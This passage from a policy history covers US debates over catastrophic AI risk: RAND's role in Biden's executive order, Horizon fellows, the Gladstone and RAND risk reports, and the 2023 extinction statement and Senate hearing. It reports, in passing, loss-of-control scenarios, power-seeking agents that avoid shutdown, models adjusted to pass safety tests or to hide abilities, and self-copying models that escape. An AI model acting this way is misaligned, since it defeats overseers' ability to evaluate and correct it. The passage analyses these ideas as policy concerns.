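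The story led to questions from Senator Cruz, who had chaired the 2016 hearing and was now the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee. In a letter to Matheny dated September 13, 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he cited Politico and wrote that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in Section 4, which contained the reporting rules. He also claimed that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, director of a RAND center on technology and security, had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed it.

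Cruz also listed the financial and personal ties. Open Philanthropy had given RAND about $16 million in 2023. Cruz noted that Matheny sat on Horizon's board and described him as one of five members of a trust that oversees Anthropic. According to Anthropic, Matheny had stepped down from the trust in December 2023. Cruz told RAND to explain its role by September 27 and to name every employee who had advised the government on the order. Because his party was in the minority, he could not issue a subpoena on his own.

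Some parts of the letter are weaker than others. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Much of the letter accused the administration of wanting to use AI rules to censor speech, and relied on RAND's separate research into misinformation. The match between Alstott's testimony and the order suggests influence but does not show who had the ideas first, since several groups were making similar proposals that year. The written drafts are better evidence because they show that RAND's people were directly involved in the process.

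RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday defended its help with Biden's executive order as part of its ordinary business of conducting and sharing research, as reported in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). In 2025 a spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, that RAND's researchers had supplied technical expertise when policymakers asked for it, and that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI. RAND's account and Politico's are compatible if officials asked for help and RAND's staff responded with draft text.

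The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* made a similar complaint about Buchanan, who had gone from CSET to the White House on leave from Georgetown. He replied that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken direction only from the president and his senior aides. He pointed out that President Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

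### How other fellowships compare

Outside funding for congressional staff long predates concern about AI. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s. TechCongress, a nonprofit that sends technologists to congressional offices, placed 15 people in its 2026 group, its 16th, according to its *Where They're Serving*. Its fellows cover data privacy, energy and cybersecurity as well as AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) describes fellows working on testing frontier models for government use and on protection against biological threats, subjects closer to Horizon's.

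In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. These companies had a more direct commercial interest in AI law than Open Philanthropy did. The association acted as an intermediary between the companies and the fellows, much as Horizon did between its donors and fellows, and in both cases the host offices directed the fellows' work.

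Horizon covered a narrower range of subjects than the general schemes and at first depended heavily on a single funder with a known view about the future of AI. Anyone who considers that dependence disqualifying should also object to the company-funded fellows. The simplest remedy for both would be for Congress to pay for its own experts. Zwetsloot seemed to agree, and told the Chronicle that the government needed this capacity "in-house, permanently".

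### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The critics Politico quoted also accused the network of pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks instead of rules that would constrain technology companies now. Venkatasubramanian mocked the message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you." If he was right, the fellows could have done harm by using up Congress's limited time, even if everything they wrote was accurate.

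The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They ran three online survey experiments, with plans registered in advance, on 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked how worried people were about each kind of risk.

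Participants who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms stayed as high as before. This counts against the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. In all the experiments, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry about AI, but weaker evidence about Congress. Someone answering a survey can rate every risk as serious, but a committee that uses its one free morning for engineered pandemics cannot also use it for lending discrimination. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines soon after people read them, whereas a fellow may advise the same senator for a year.

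To test the charge on legislators, a researcher would have to count something scarce, such as hearing days, staff hours or bills that reach a vote. The researcher could compare offices that hosted fellows with similar offices that didn't, before and after the fellows arrived. Even then, offices that already cared about catastrophic risk might have been more likely to ask for a fellow. Until someone runs such a study, the charge remains plausible for Congress and largely unsupported for the public.

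### The dispute since 2025

In 2023 the best-known complaint was that the network helped large AI companies by steering Congress away from rules that would bind them. By 2025 conservative critics said it was holding back the American AI industry. Many effective altruists supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, and the Washington Examiner found two fellows whose published profiles mentioned work on such limits. One had worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls.

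The Examiner also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips, and senators added it to their version of the NDAA. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The fellow's influence is little more than a suspicion, since many Republicans who distrust China wanted similar limits without advice from Horizon.

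Horizon answered that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum". The Examiner's own count gives this some support, with nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited from the program, and some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. The balance between parties makes the program harder to describe as an arm of the Democratic Party, but it doesn't show that the fellows' views on AI risk were balanced.

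In September 2026 the Trump administration joined the attack on effective altruism. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its research chief, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous", according to Forlini. Horizon fellows have worked at both the Department of War and the White House, according to the Horizon notice at Rutgers. Forlini also cited a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, so discrediting the movement would not end public concern about that risk.

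Other critics also focused on the funding. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organizations that warn about AI. Open Philanthropy had renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity that year. He can no longer profit personally from those shares, but the charity still gains if their value rises.

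The same problem may soon apply to far more money. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a coming wave of AI safety funding, at $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. Groups that want the government to restrain AI companies would then rely more on donors whose wealth comes from those companies.

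## 2022 to 2024: the reports the government commissioned

Private donors paid for much of the advice described so far, but between 2022 and 2024 the federal government also paid for two studies of catastrophic risk. The State Department hired Gladstone AI, a four-person company, to write about AI alone. Congress required the other study by law, and in it RAND assessed AI alongside hazards such as nuclear war and asteroids.

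### Briefings in search of an office

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris started an AI company in 2016. They took it through Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley start-up program then run by Sam Altman, who later became chief executive of OpenAI. The brothers concluded from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, that AI was about to improve much faster, as Jeremie Harris explained in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. They expected larger models to keep getting more capable. In 2021 they founded Gladstone with Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department.

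The three men briefed everyone from cabinet secretaries to working-level staff. Many officials at the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. This was to be expected, since no agency had a program on the subject. Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, later credited the Gladstone team with bringing the department's leaders up to speed well before ChatGPT was released. Gladstone AI (2024) published his remark in a press release, so it is not a neutral assessment, but it suggests that the briefings reached senior officials.

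In late 2021 the Harrises found an office that saw AI as part of its job, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. Its teams work with other agencies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and on risks from emerging technologies. In October 2022, after briefings from Jeremie Harris and Beall, the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the contract, which was dated November 2022 and worth $250,000, according to public records. The bureau had sought the report before the public excitement that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30.

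Gladstone had told officials about a problem and then sold them a study of it. This is common in government contracting, and other firms could have bid, but the company had a commercial interest in finding that the subject deserved more attention. TIME pointed out that parts of the finished plan call for heavy spending on educating officials about AI, and Gladstone sells that kind of training.

The company was more independent of the donors behind the fellowships. It took no venture capital or donations, and most of its revenue came from the government. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who himself worries about extinction, wrote that the company had no funding from or link to effective altruism (Mowshowitz 2024, *On the Gladstone Report*).

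### Two risks and five lines of effort

Gladstone delivered its 247-page report, *Defense in Depth*, to the State Department on February 26, 2024, and published it on March 11. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) stated on the first page that their views "do not reflect the views" of the department or the government. They worked on the report for thirteen months and talked to more than 200 people, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, computing and security experts, and employees of the leading AI companies.

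They wrote about two kinds of catastrophic risk. The first is weaponization, in which people use AI to design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or to control swarms of robots. Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* quotes their example of a user who types a one-line command to crash the North American electric grid and gets a working attack. The second is loss of control. They argued that sufficiently advanced systems built with current techniques might be uncontrollable and might act against people by default.

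They thought competition made both risks worse. The first company to build artificial general intelligence, defined as AI able to outperform humans across all economic and strategic fields, might capture most of the profits. Each company therefore had a strong reason to move fast and little reason to spend money on safety or on protecting its models from theft. A foreign government that stole an advanced model could use it as a weapon without doing the research needed to build it.

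Gladstone described these risks in terms that suited its client, which may have influenced them. The executive summary refers to risks "like" those of weapons of mass destruction, and to supply chain controls and an international agency to verify compliance. These ideas are all familiar to people who work on nuclear proliferation. Mowshowitz observed that many national security officials can engage only with a concrete scenario, preferably one with a foreign enemy in it. Loss of control may be the larger danger, as he believed, but it is harder to explain to them than weaponization because it rarely provides such a scenario.

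The plan had five "lines of effort":

- In the next one to three years, the president would set up an observatory to track advanced AI, a task force on AI safety, interim rules for developers, and tighter controls on the supply of chips.
- Agencies would train their staff, agree on warning signs of an AI emergency and prepare contingency plans.
- The government would pay for research on AI safety and develop technical standards.
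- Congress would create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with the power to license developers, and would make companies and individuals liable for serious harm.
- The United States would seek a treaty, an International AI Agency to monitor compliance, and joint controls with its allies on the AI supply chain.

A cautious official could accept much of the first three, and Mowshowitz thought most of this would be hard to object to in principle. The fourth contains the proposals that would have changed the industry.

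### Compute thresholds

Harris and colleagues built their licensing scheme around a "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch that matched the best existing one. The term resembles one from nuclear policy, where breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. A regulator would decide how much warning the government needs, then restrict computing power so that nobody could catch up faster than that. In their worked example, the regulator wants 18 months' warning under worst-case assumptions before anyone could train a model equal to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

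The scheme sorted models into tiers by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. As Mowshowitz summarized it, Tier 2 started at 10<sup>23</sup> operations, Tier 3 at 10<sup>24</sup> and Tier 4 at 10<sup>25</sup>. A model could also enter Tier 3 by scoring 70 percent on a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Companies at the frontier would need permission to train and release models above one threshold, and training a model above a higher threshold would be a crime. Mowshowitz understood Tier 4 to cover models that Gladstone considered too dangerous to develop for now.

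These numbers were very low. An outside estimate put the training of GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would have placed a product already on sale in the forbidden tier. (TIME described the example limit as just above GPT-4, which shows how rough such estimates are.) President Biden's executive order of October 2023 only required developers to report to the government above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while Gladstone's example would have banned models trained with a tenth of that. Mowshowitz, who supported the structure of the scheme, thought 10<sup>27</sup> was the lowest realistic level for a ban.

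A member of the Gladstone team replied to Mowshowitz that all the thresholds were examples, not recommendations, and were there to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set. The team member added that any fixed number would have been out of date by the time officials had digested the report. Mowshowitz accepted this but said readers would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway, so the team would have done better to use ones it would actually pick.

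The reply is accurate, since the executive summary tells regulators to set their own thresholds. But it leaves open the most important question, which is where the threshold would be, and no one could estimate the plan's effects without knowing that. A ban at 10<sup>25</sup> would have stopped companies from training at a scale they had already reached, while a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> would probably have affected no model then available.

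Compute thresholds also become less effective over time. As researchers find more efficient training methods, a model trained below the limit can do what once required one above it, and a legal limit gives companies another reason to look for such methods. Gladstone acknowledged this problem and suggested that the new agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this might harm American companies and prove unworkable. Mowshowitz thought such controls went too far.

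### A ban on publishing model weights

Gladstone's most unpopular recommendation was that the authorities "urgently" consider whether to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences for offenders. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Some companies publish them so that anyone can download, run and modify the model.

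The reasons for the proposal were that anyone who has open weights can cheaply remove the model's safety training, and that the developer cannot take the weights back. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source software was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the team had spent a long time looking for an alternative. But he said that a published model that looks safe might later turn out to be dangerous, and nobody could do anything about it then.

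VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* reported that William Falcon, the chief executive of the open source company Lightning AI, called the claim that open models threatened humanity "very silly". He thought closed models were more likely to cause such a disaster. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed that open models made the risks harder to manage but wondered whether a ban would simply move the open source community to Europe. That objection is hard to answer without an international agreement, which came last in Gladstone's sequence.

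The Commerce Department reached a different conclusion within five months. In July 2024, its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence about the marginal risk of open weights to justify restricting them. Marginal risk is the danger that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models and other tools. NTIA advised the government to collect more evidence and keep the option of restricting some future models.

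### Interviews, estimates and theory

The new evidence in the report came from the interviews. One employee described a "lax approach to safety" at a laboratory that did not want to slow down, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. Another worried that a laboratory expecting to build general AI soon had no adequate way to contain it. Technical staff at several companies privately doubted that their security could withstand a determined attempt to steal a model. Jeremie Harris later told The Washington Times (2024) that people took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work.

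Gladstone had good reason not to name the speakers or their employers, because many of the speakers thought they would lose influence inside the company if they went public. But anonymity makes the accounts impossible to check, and it protects a careless laboratory as well as the employee who complained about it. The interviews are most useful on narrow factual matters, such as whether a company leaves an experimental agent unmonitored. One well-placed engineer can know that, but not how likely general AI is to escape human control.

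The selection of quotations is a bigger problem. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the team had sought out executives, skeptics and staff who build new capabilities, as well as worried researchers. The team had also held workshops where government weapons experts challenged its analysis. Even with this range of sources, a reader cannot tell how common the worrying answers were. Mowshowitz, who believed most of what the employees said, noted that a skeptic could assume they were the three most alarmed people out of 200. He wanted to know what percentage of those asked thought their laboratory was unprepared.

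One set of estimates attracted more attention than it deserved. Gladstone had asked some employees of AI laboratories to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. The team warned that the estimates were informal and probably biased. Edouard Harris then disclosed on X that only "5-10" people had answered and that 20 percent was somewhat out of line with the other answers, according to Krietzberg (2024), in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*. He added that people working on the most advanced systems had given higher figures.

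With so few respondents, the range is almost no evidence of what AI researchers in general believed. The question was also vague. Mowshowitz pointed out that an AI system that swung an election might count, because the winner can have global and irreversible effects. The year passed without any publicly known incident that most people would describe in those terms, but this is only weak evidence against the estimates, since even a 20 percent chance of disaster leaves an 80 percent chance that none occurs.

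For loss of control, the Gladstone team relied mainly on theory and ran no new experiments on frontier models. It acknowledged that there was "no direct empirical evidence" that a future general AI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely. The executive summary opens with the claim that AI is creating risks like those of weapons of mass destruction, and cites four sources: an earlier survey by the same three men, a mathematical paper on power-seeking, Jack Clark's 2022 tweet about malware, and Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with Clark.

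The mathematical paper is about idealized agents that pursue a goal perfectly. In many simple settings, most goals give such an agent a reason to keep its options open, and being switched off would leave it with none. Edouard Harris had studied the same idea, and Gladstone had built a tool called POWERplay that estimates how useful a situation is to a program trained by reward. The argument is a reason to look for power-seeking in real systems. But it cannot establish whether a model trained largely on human text has a stable goal, and much of the disagreement about loss of control is over that question.

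Gladstone's team was more cautious about test results than many people in government. Biden's executive order had asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop rigorous tests for AI models. Gladstone advised regulators not to rely on such tests, because a developer who knows the questions can adjust a model to pass them, and because it is easier to teach a model to hide a dangerous ability than to remove it. A source with direct knowledge of one laboratory thought it was already adjusting its models to pass tests. If tests can reveal dangers but cannot rule them out, a regulator needs another basis for allowing a model, and Gladstone proposed limiting computing power.

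### Hype, the super PAC and missing arguments

Many critics thought the report was hype. Krietzberg objected mainly that its argument depended on general AI, which did not exist and which many experts thought might never exist. He also faulted the team for ignoring many of the harms that AI was already causing. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, declined to comment but pointed VentureBeat to a post that seemed to mock the survey. Someone had commented under the post that a Twitter poll would be more representative.

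Gladstone had anticipated part of this. The team noted that AI companies "may also face incentives to exaggerate their near-term capabilities", and that regulation could do harm if the technology developed more slowly than expected. It also argued that the government could address catastrophic risks and present harms at the same time, each in proportion to the threat. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg he thought general AI was a long way off. He saw "a lot of hype" but also real threats, and he liked the proposals to secure the supply chain and the laboratories.

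Beall gave critics another reason for suspicion by leaving Gladstone to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It launched the day the report came out and aimed to get an AI safety law passed by the end of 2024. His co-founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was a Republican consultant who had worked with the early Tea Party movement. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the PAC was entirely independent and that Gladstone had no part in its timing. He described Gladstone's role as "a neutral source of expert technical analysis".

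That description is hard to reconcile with the fact that one of the three writers was campaigning for AI safety legislation on the day the report came out. The findings may still be correct, but *Defense in Depth* is best read as the work of people who had already concluded that the government must act. Beall continued to argue for government action, including in testimony to Congress in 2025.

Mowshowitz thought the report failed to address the best arguments against regulation, including that legislators and lobbyists might turn a careful proposal into a clumsy law and that large companies might use the new agency against smaller rivals. He also asked why China would sign a treaty that left the United States and its allies in control of the chips. He still supported regulation, but a State Department official considering the plan would have needed answers to these objections.

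### What the government did with the plan

The State Department did not answer TIME's questions, including whether it had added AI to the list of risks the bureau monitors. One of its officials confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report, but stressed that it did not represent the government's views. A White House spokeswoman did not endorse the plan, but praised Biden's existing executive order and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation, Egan reported.

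The department's International Security Advisory Board also produced a report on AI and arms control at the request of Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary responsible for those subjects, according to ExecutiveGov. The board's recommendations included working with the intelligence agencies on nonproliferation and deterrence, a more conventional program than licensing AI developers.

Allen had told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training above a threshold without some outside shock. In the period that followed, Congress created neither the licensing agency nor the ban. In June 2024 Gladstone AI turned to Congress with a policy guide and a series of briefings. The guide called for a tiered licensing system, a liability law and protection for whistleblowers, and asked committees to hold open hearings on licensing and liability. It also argued that developers should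 show that a model would be safe before building it. This was a demanding standard because nobody could reliably predict what a new model would be able to do.

The report probably affected public discussion more than policy. CNN and TIME brought its warning of an "extinction-level threat to the human species" to millions of people, with the State Department's name attached. Both outlets included the disclaimer, and their headlines called the report "commissioned" instead of attributing the warning to the department. Still, government sponsorship gave the argument a standing it would have lacked coming from a private company. Mowshowitz thought this was the report's main value, since people who had never considered the danger might now feel they had "social permission" to take it seriously.

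### A study required by law

Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act on June 23, 2022, with Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, as cosponsor. They were the senior members of their parties on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, to which the Senate referred the bill. Another senator from each party later joined them. Peters initially presented the bill as a way to keep the country running after unlikely but exceptionally lethal disasters, such as a supervolcano eruption or a solar flare, according to the committee's *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*. When the committee approved the bill, he and Portman also presented it as a way to counter risks from AI, according to the committee's *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*.

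This breadth made the bill easier to support. A senator could vote for it because of the recent pandemic, or to protect the government's ability to function after an attack, without taking a view on superintelligence. The Federation of American Scientists supported the bill in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, arguing mainly that pandemics and climate change had caught the government unprepared. The bill also placed no requirements on companies, so industry had little reason to oppose it.

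The committee sent its report on the bill to the Senate on December 13, 2022. Ten days later it became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2023. The original bill would have had the president set up an interagency committee to assess the risks, according to ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*. The final text, now in the U.S. Code, instead required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate the assessment.

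The law defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" on a global scale, and existential risk as the potential for human extinction (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). Most researchers define existential risk more broadly. If AI systems took permanent control of the world and left everyone alive, they would call it an existential catastrophe, but under the law it would count only as a global catastrophe.

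Congress wanted expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years. The first assessment was due within a year, and new ones are due every ten years after that. According to the text reproduced by PolicyRisk, they go to the committees that oversee homeland security, emergency management and the armed forces, but not to the Senate Commerce Committee, which would normally handle rules for AI companies. Congress had asked for advice on preparing for disasters, and sending it to these committees made it less likely to lead to rules for developers.

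### AI beside asteroids and nuclear war

The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to a research center that RAND runs for it. A 2002 law allows the department to set up such centers for independent analysis, and their findings need not reflect the department's policy (RAND, 2024). The public version of the assessment appeared at the end of October 2024, about ten months after the deadline for the first report.

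Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) examined six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. According to a RAND newsletter, they concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably grow further in the next decade. The risk from asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes should stay constant, so the increase must come from some of the other four hazards, all of which depend heavily on what people do.

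Some of these hazards are much easier to quantify than others. Geologists can date past eruptions, and astronomers can count craters and track objects that might hit the Earth, so both can estimate how often a large event occurs. Nuclear war has a much shorter record, consisting of one war in which a country used the bomb and several crises in which none did. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so any probability for one has to come from expert judgment about technology that does not exist yet. Gladstone's 4 to 20 percent is based on this kind of judgment, and an estimate from more carefully gathered opinions would be too.

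Van Abel and colleagues therefore described the ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe instead of building the chapter around a single probability. AI might make nuclear war or a pandemic more likely, damage the environment, or disrupt governments, economies and critical infrastructure. It might also lead to what they called "global human disempowerment", which is similar to the loss of control Gladstone described. They separately discussed the uncertainty, the timing, and the difficulty of finding and correcting errors in AI systems.

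This approach treats AI largely as something that makes other dangers worse, which helps emergency planners. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already has plans for pandemics, and it can ask how an engineered virus would differ from a natural one. It has no comparable starting point for people losing control of AI systems. But the approach also makes the six hazards harder to rank. If someone uses AI to design a virus, the deaths belong under both AI and pandemics, so an analyst who added the two risks would count those deaths twice.

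### How the two reports compare

A single bureau commissioned Gladstone's report to help with a decision of its own, and it could drop the subject at any time. Congress required the department by law to produce RAND's assessment, whether or not the department's leaders were interested, and set the questions in advance. That legal duty gave RAND's work a more secure place in government, but it also came with a broad mandate in which AI was one of six subjects.

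The Gladstone and RAND reports differed just as much in method. Gladstone collected testimony that nobody outside the companies had seen and used it to write a detailed plan. RAND's researchers compared hazards using existing knowledge, which made their conclusions easier to check but offered informed readers less new information. A legislator would have learned more from Gladstone about what was going on inside the laboratories, but RAND would have been the better source on whether AI belonged on the same list as nuclear war, because it had less at stake in the answer.

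RAND also had ties, through Matheny's background and Open Philanthropy's grants. But those grants supported other programs, and the hazard assessment came from RAND's homeland security division. Its finding that overall risk was rising was based on several hazards, not just AI.

Neither report led directly to a rule for AI companies, but RAND's established that a federal department could list AI among the threats to civilization in a document required by Congress, which would have been hard to imagine in 2016. Espinosa, Lathrop and colleagues condensed its findings and recommendations into a 12-page brief, a more practical length for congressional staff. The law requires a new assessment only every ten years, an interval better suited to risks such as volcanoes than to AI, and the next is not due until December 2033.

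## 2023: open letters, testimony and the Senate forums

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and its more capable model GPT-4 the following March. Anyone in Congress could try the chatbot, whereas a commissioned report reaches only a few officials. By May, senators and their staff had asked chatbots for a Garth Brooks song, a speech about the Supreme Court and a post about a crowded polling place. The generated post included an invented address for voters to go to. A popular product, rather than a disaster, had opened what John Kingdon called a policy window, and people who had worried about AI for years suddenly had an audience.

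### Two open letters and a White House meeting

The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the mild open letter of 2015, made a far stronger demand in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, dated March 22, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if that could not happen quickly. It also called for a dedicated regulator, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The signers quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before new training runs might become important "at some point", and said that point had come.

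More than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter in March, but few of them worked at the leading laboratories, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The number of signatories later passed 31,000. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs in the same paragraph as loss of control of civilization, so people could sign it for very different reasons.

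On March 30 a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the signers wanted. Jean-Pierre pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, and to a "comprehensive process" under way, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. The reporter then brought up Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, the safety nonprofit, who had written in TIME that AI would probably kill everyone unless developers stopped indefinitely. People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre called it "pretty dramatic" and moved on. Her first answer dealt with only part of the letter, since the blueprint covers discrimination, privacy and unsafe products but not AI systems that people cannot control.

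On May 4 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. President Biden dropped by and told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to the Associated Press' *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* (2023). The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* (2023) lists risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but does not mention extinction. Officials asked the companies to be more open about their systems, make it possible to test them, and protect them from attackers. Harris said afterwards that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products, as The American Bazaar reported in *Harris shares concerns about the risks associated with AI*. No federal law yet set safety duties specifically for AI models like theirs.

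On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

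Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he had kept the text short so that people who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could sign. He called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, said the aim was to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming extreme.

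No laboratory was willing to do what the pause letter asked. The extinction statement made no specific request, so even people rushing to build the technology could easily sign it, but officials had nothing to act on. When asked about the statement, Jean-Pierre said only that the country had to reduce AI's risks in order to seize its opportunities. Critics suspected the statement was public relations or an attempt to shape regulation, according to Wikipedia's *Statement on AI risk of extinction*.

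In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council had attributed the fear of extinction to science fiction and a few industry leaders. After the statement came out on May 30, 2023, officials could no longer plausibly claim that leading AI scientists did not share that fear. The signatories agreed that the risk deserved attention, but signing did not indicate how likely they thought it was.

### The May hearing

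On May 16, two weeks before the statement came out, Altman testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and well-known critic of AI, also testified. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing with a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and read in his own voice, which software had cloned from his speeches.

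John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what two or three rules they would make as "queen or king for a day". The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records their answers. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. He also wanted independent audits, and tests that a model must pass before release, including one to check whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet.

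Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman where the threshold should be. Altman said computing power would be the easiest measure, but he preferred a threshold based on dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He told another senator that existing models did not need such a scheme, but that he wanted one as AI systems approached artificial general intelligence.

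Marcus proposed a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new medicines, before a company offers a product to 100 million people. An agency would then monitor the product and could recall it. He also wanted funding for research on making AI trustworthy and an international body for AI safety.

Montgomery argued for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI instead of for the technology itself. The riskiest uses would face the strictest rules, companies would have to test those uses for bias, and people would always know when they were dealing with a machine. She did not think this required a new agency, which astonished Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican. He compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a license. Later, under friendlier questioning from Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, she agreed she could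 imagine a need for a new agency.

Montgomery's approach of regulating uses works well for a bank's lending software, which has one purpose. But a general model has thousands of uses, and Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud. Rules about uses are weakest against loss of control, because they apply once someone deploys a model, and a model that can copy itself might escape while its developer is still testing it.

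Before the other senators asked anything, Blumenthal read out a line from a 2015 blog post by Altman, which said that superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which the senator called his own biggest nightmare. The post was about machines that might destroy every human, so Altman cannot have meant unemployment. But Altman did not correct him, and instead talked about jobs, saying he expected the new ones to be better.

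Marcus interjected that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Altman replied that he feared the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He did not name any of them, but two weeks later he signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

Blumenthal may have understood more than his question suggests. Near the end of the hearing he mentioned he had talked to Altman privately, and said the dangers of more capable systems might be closer than many people appreciated. He may have thought voters would care more about their jobs. Either way, someone watching would have learned little about why AI researchers feared losing control of their systems.

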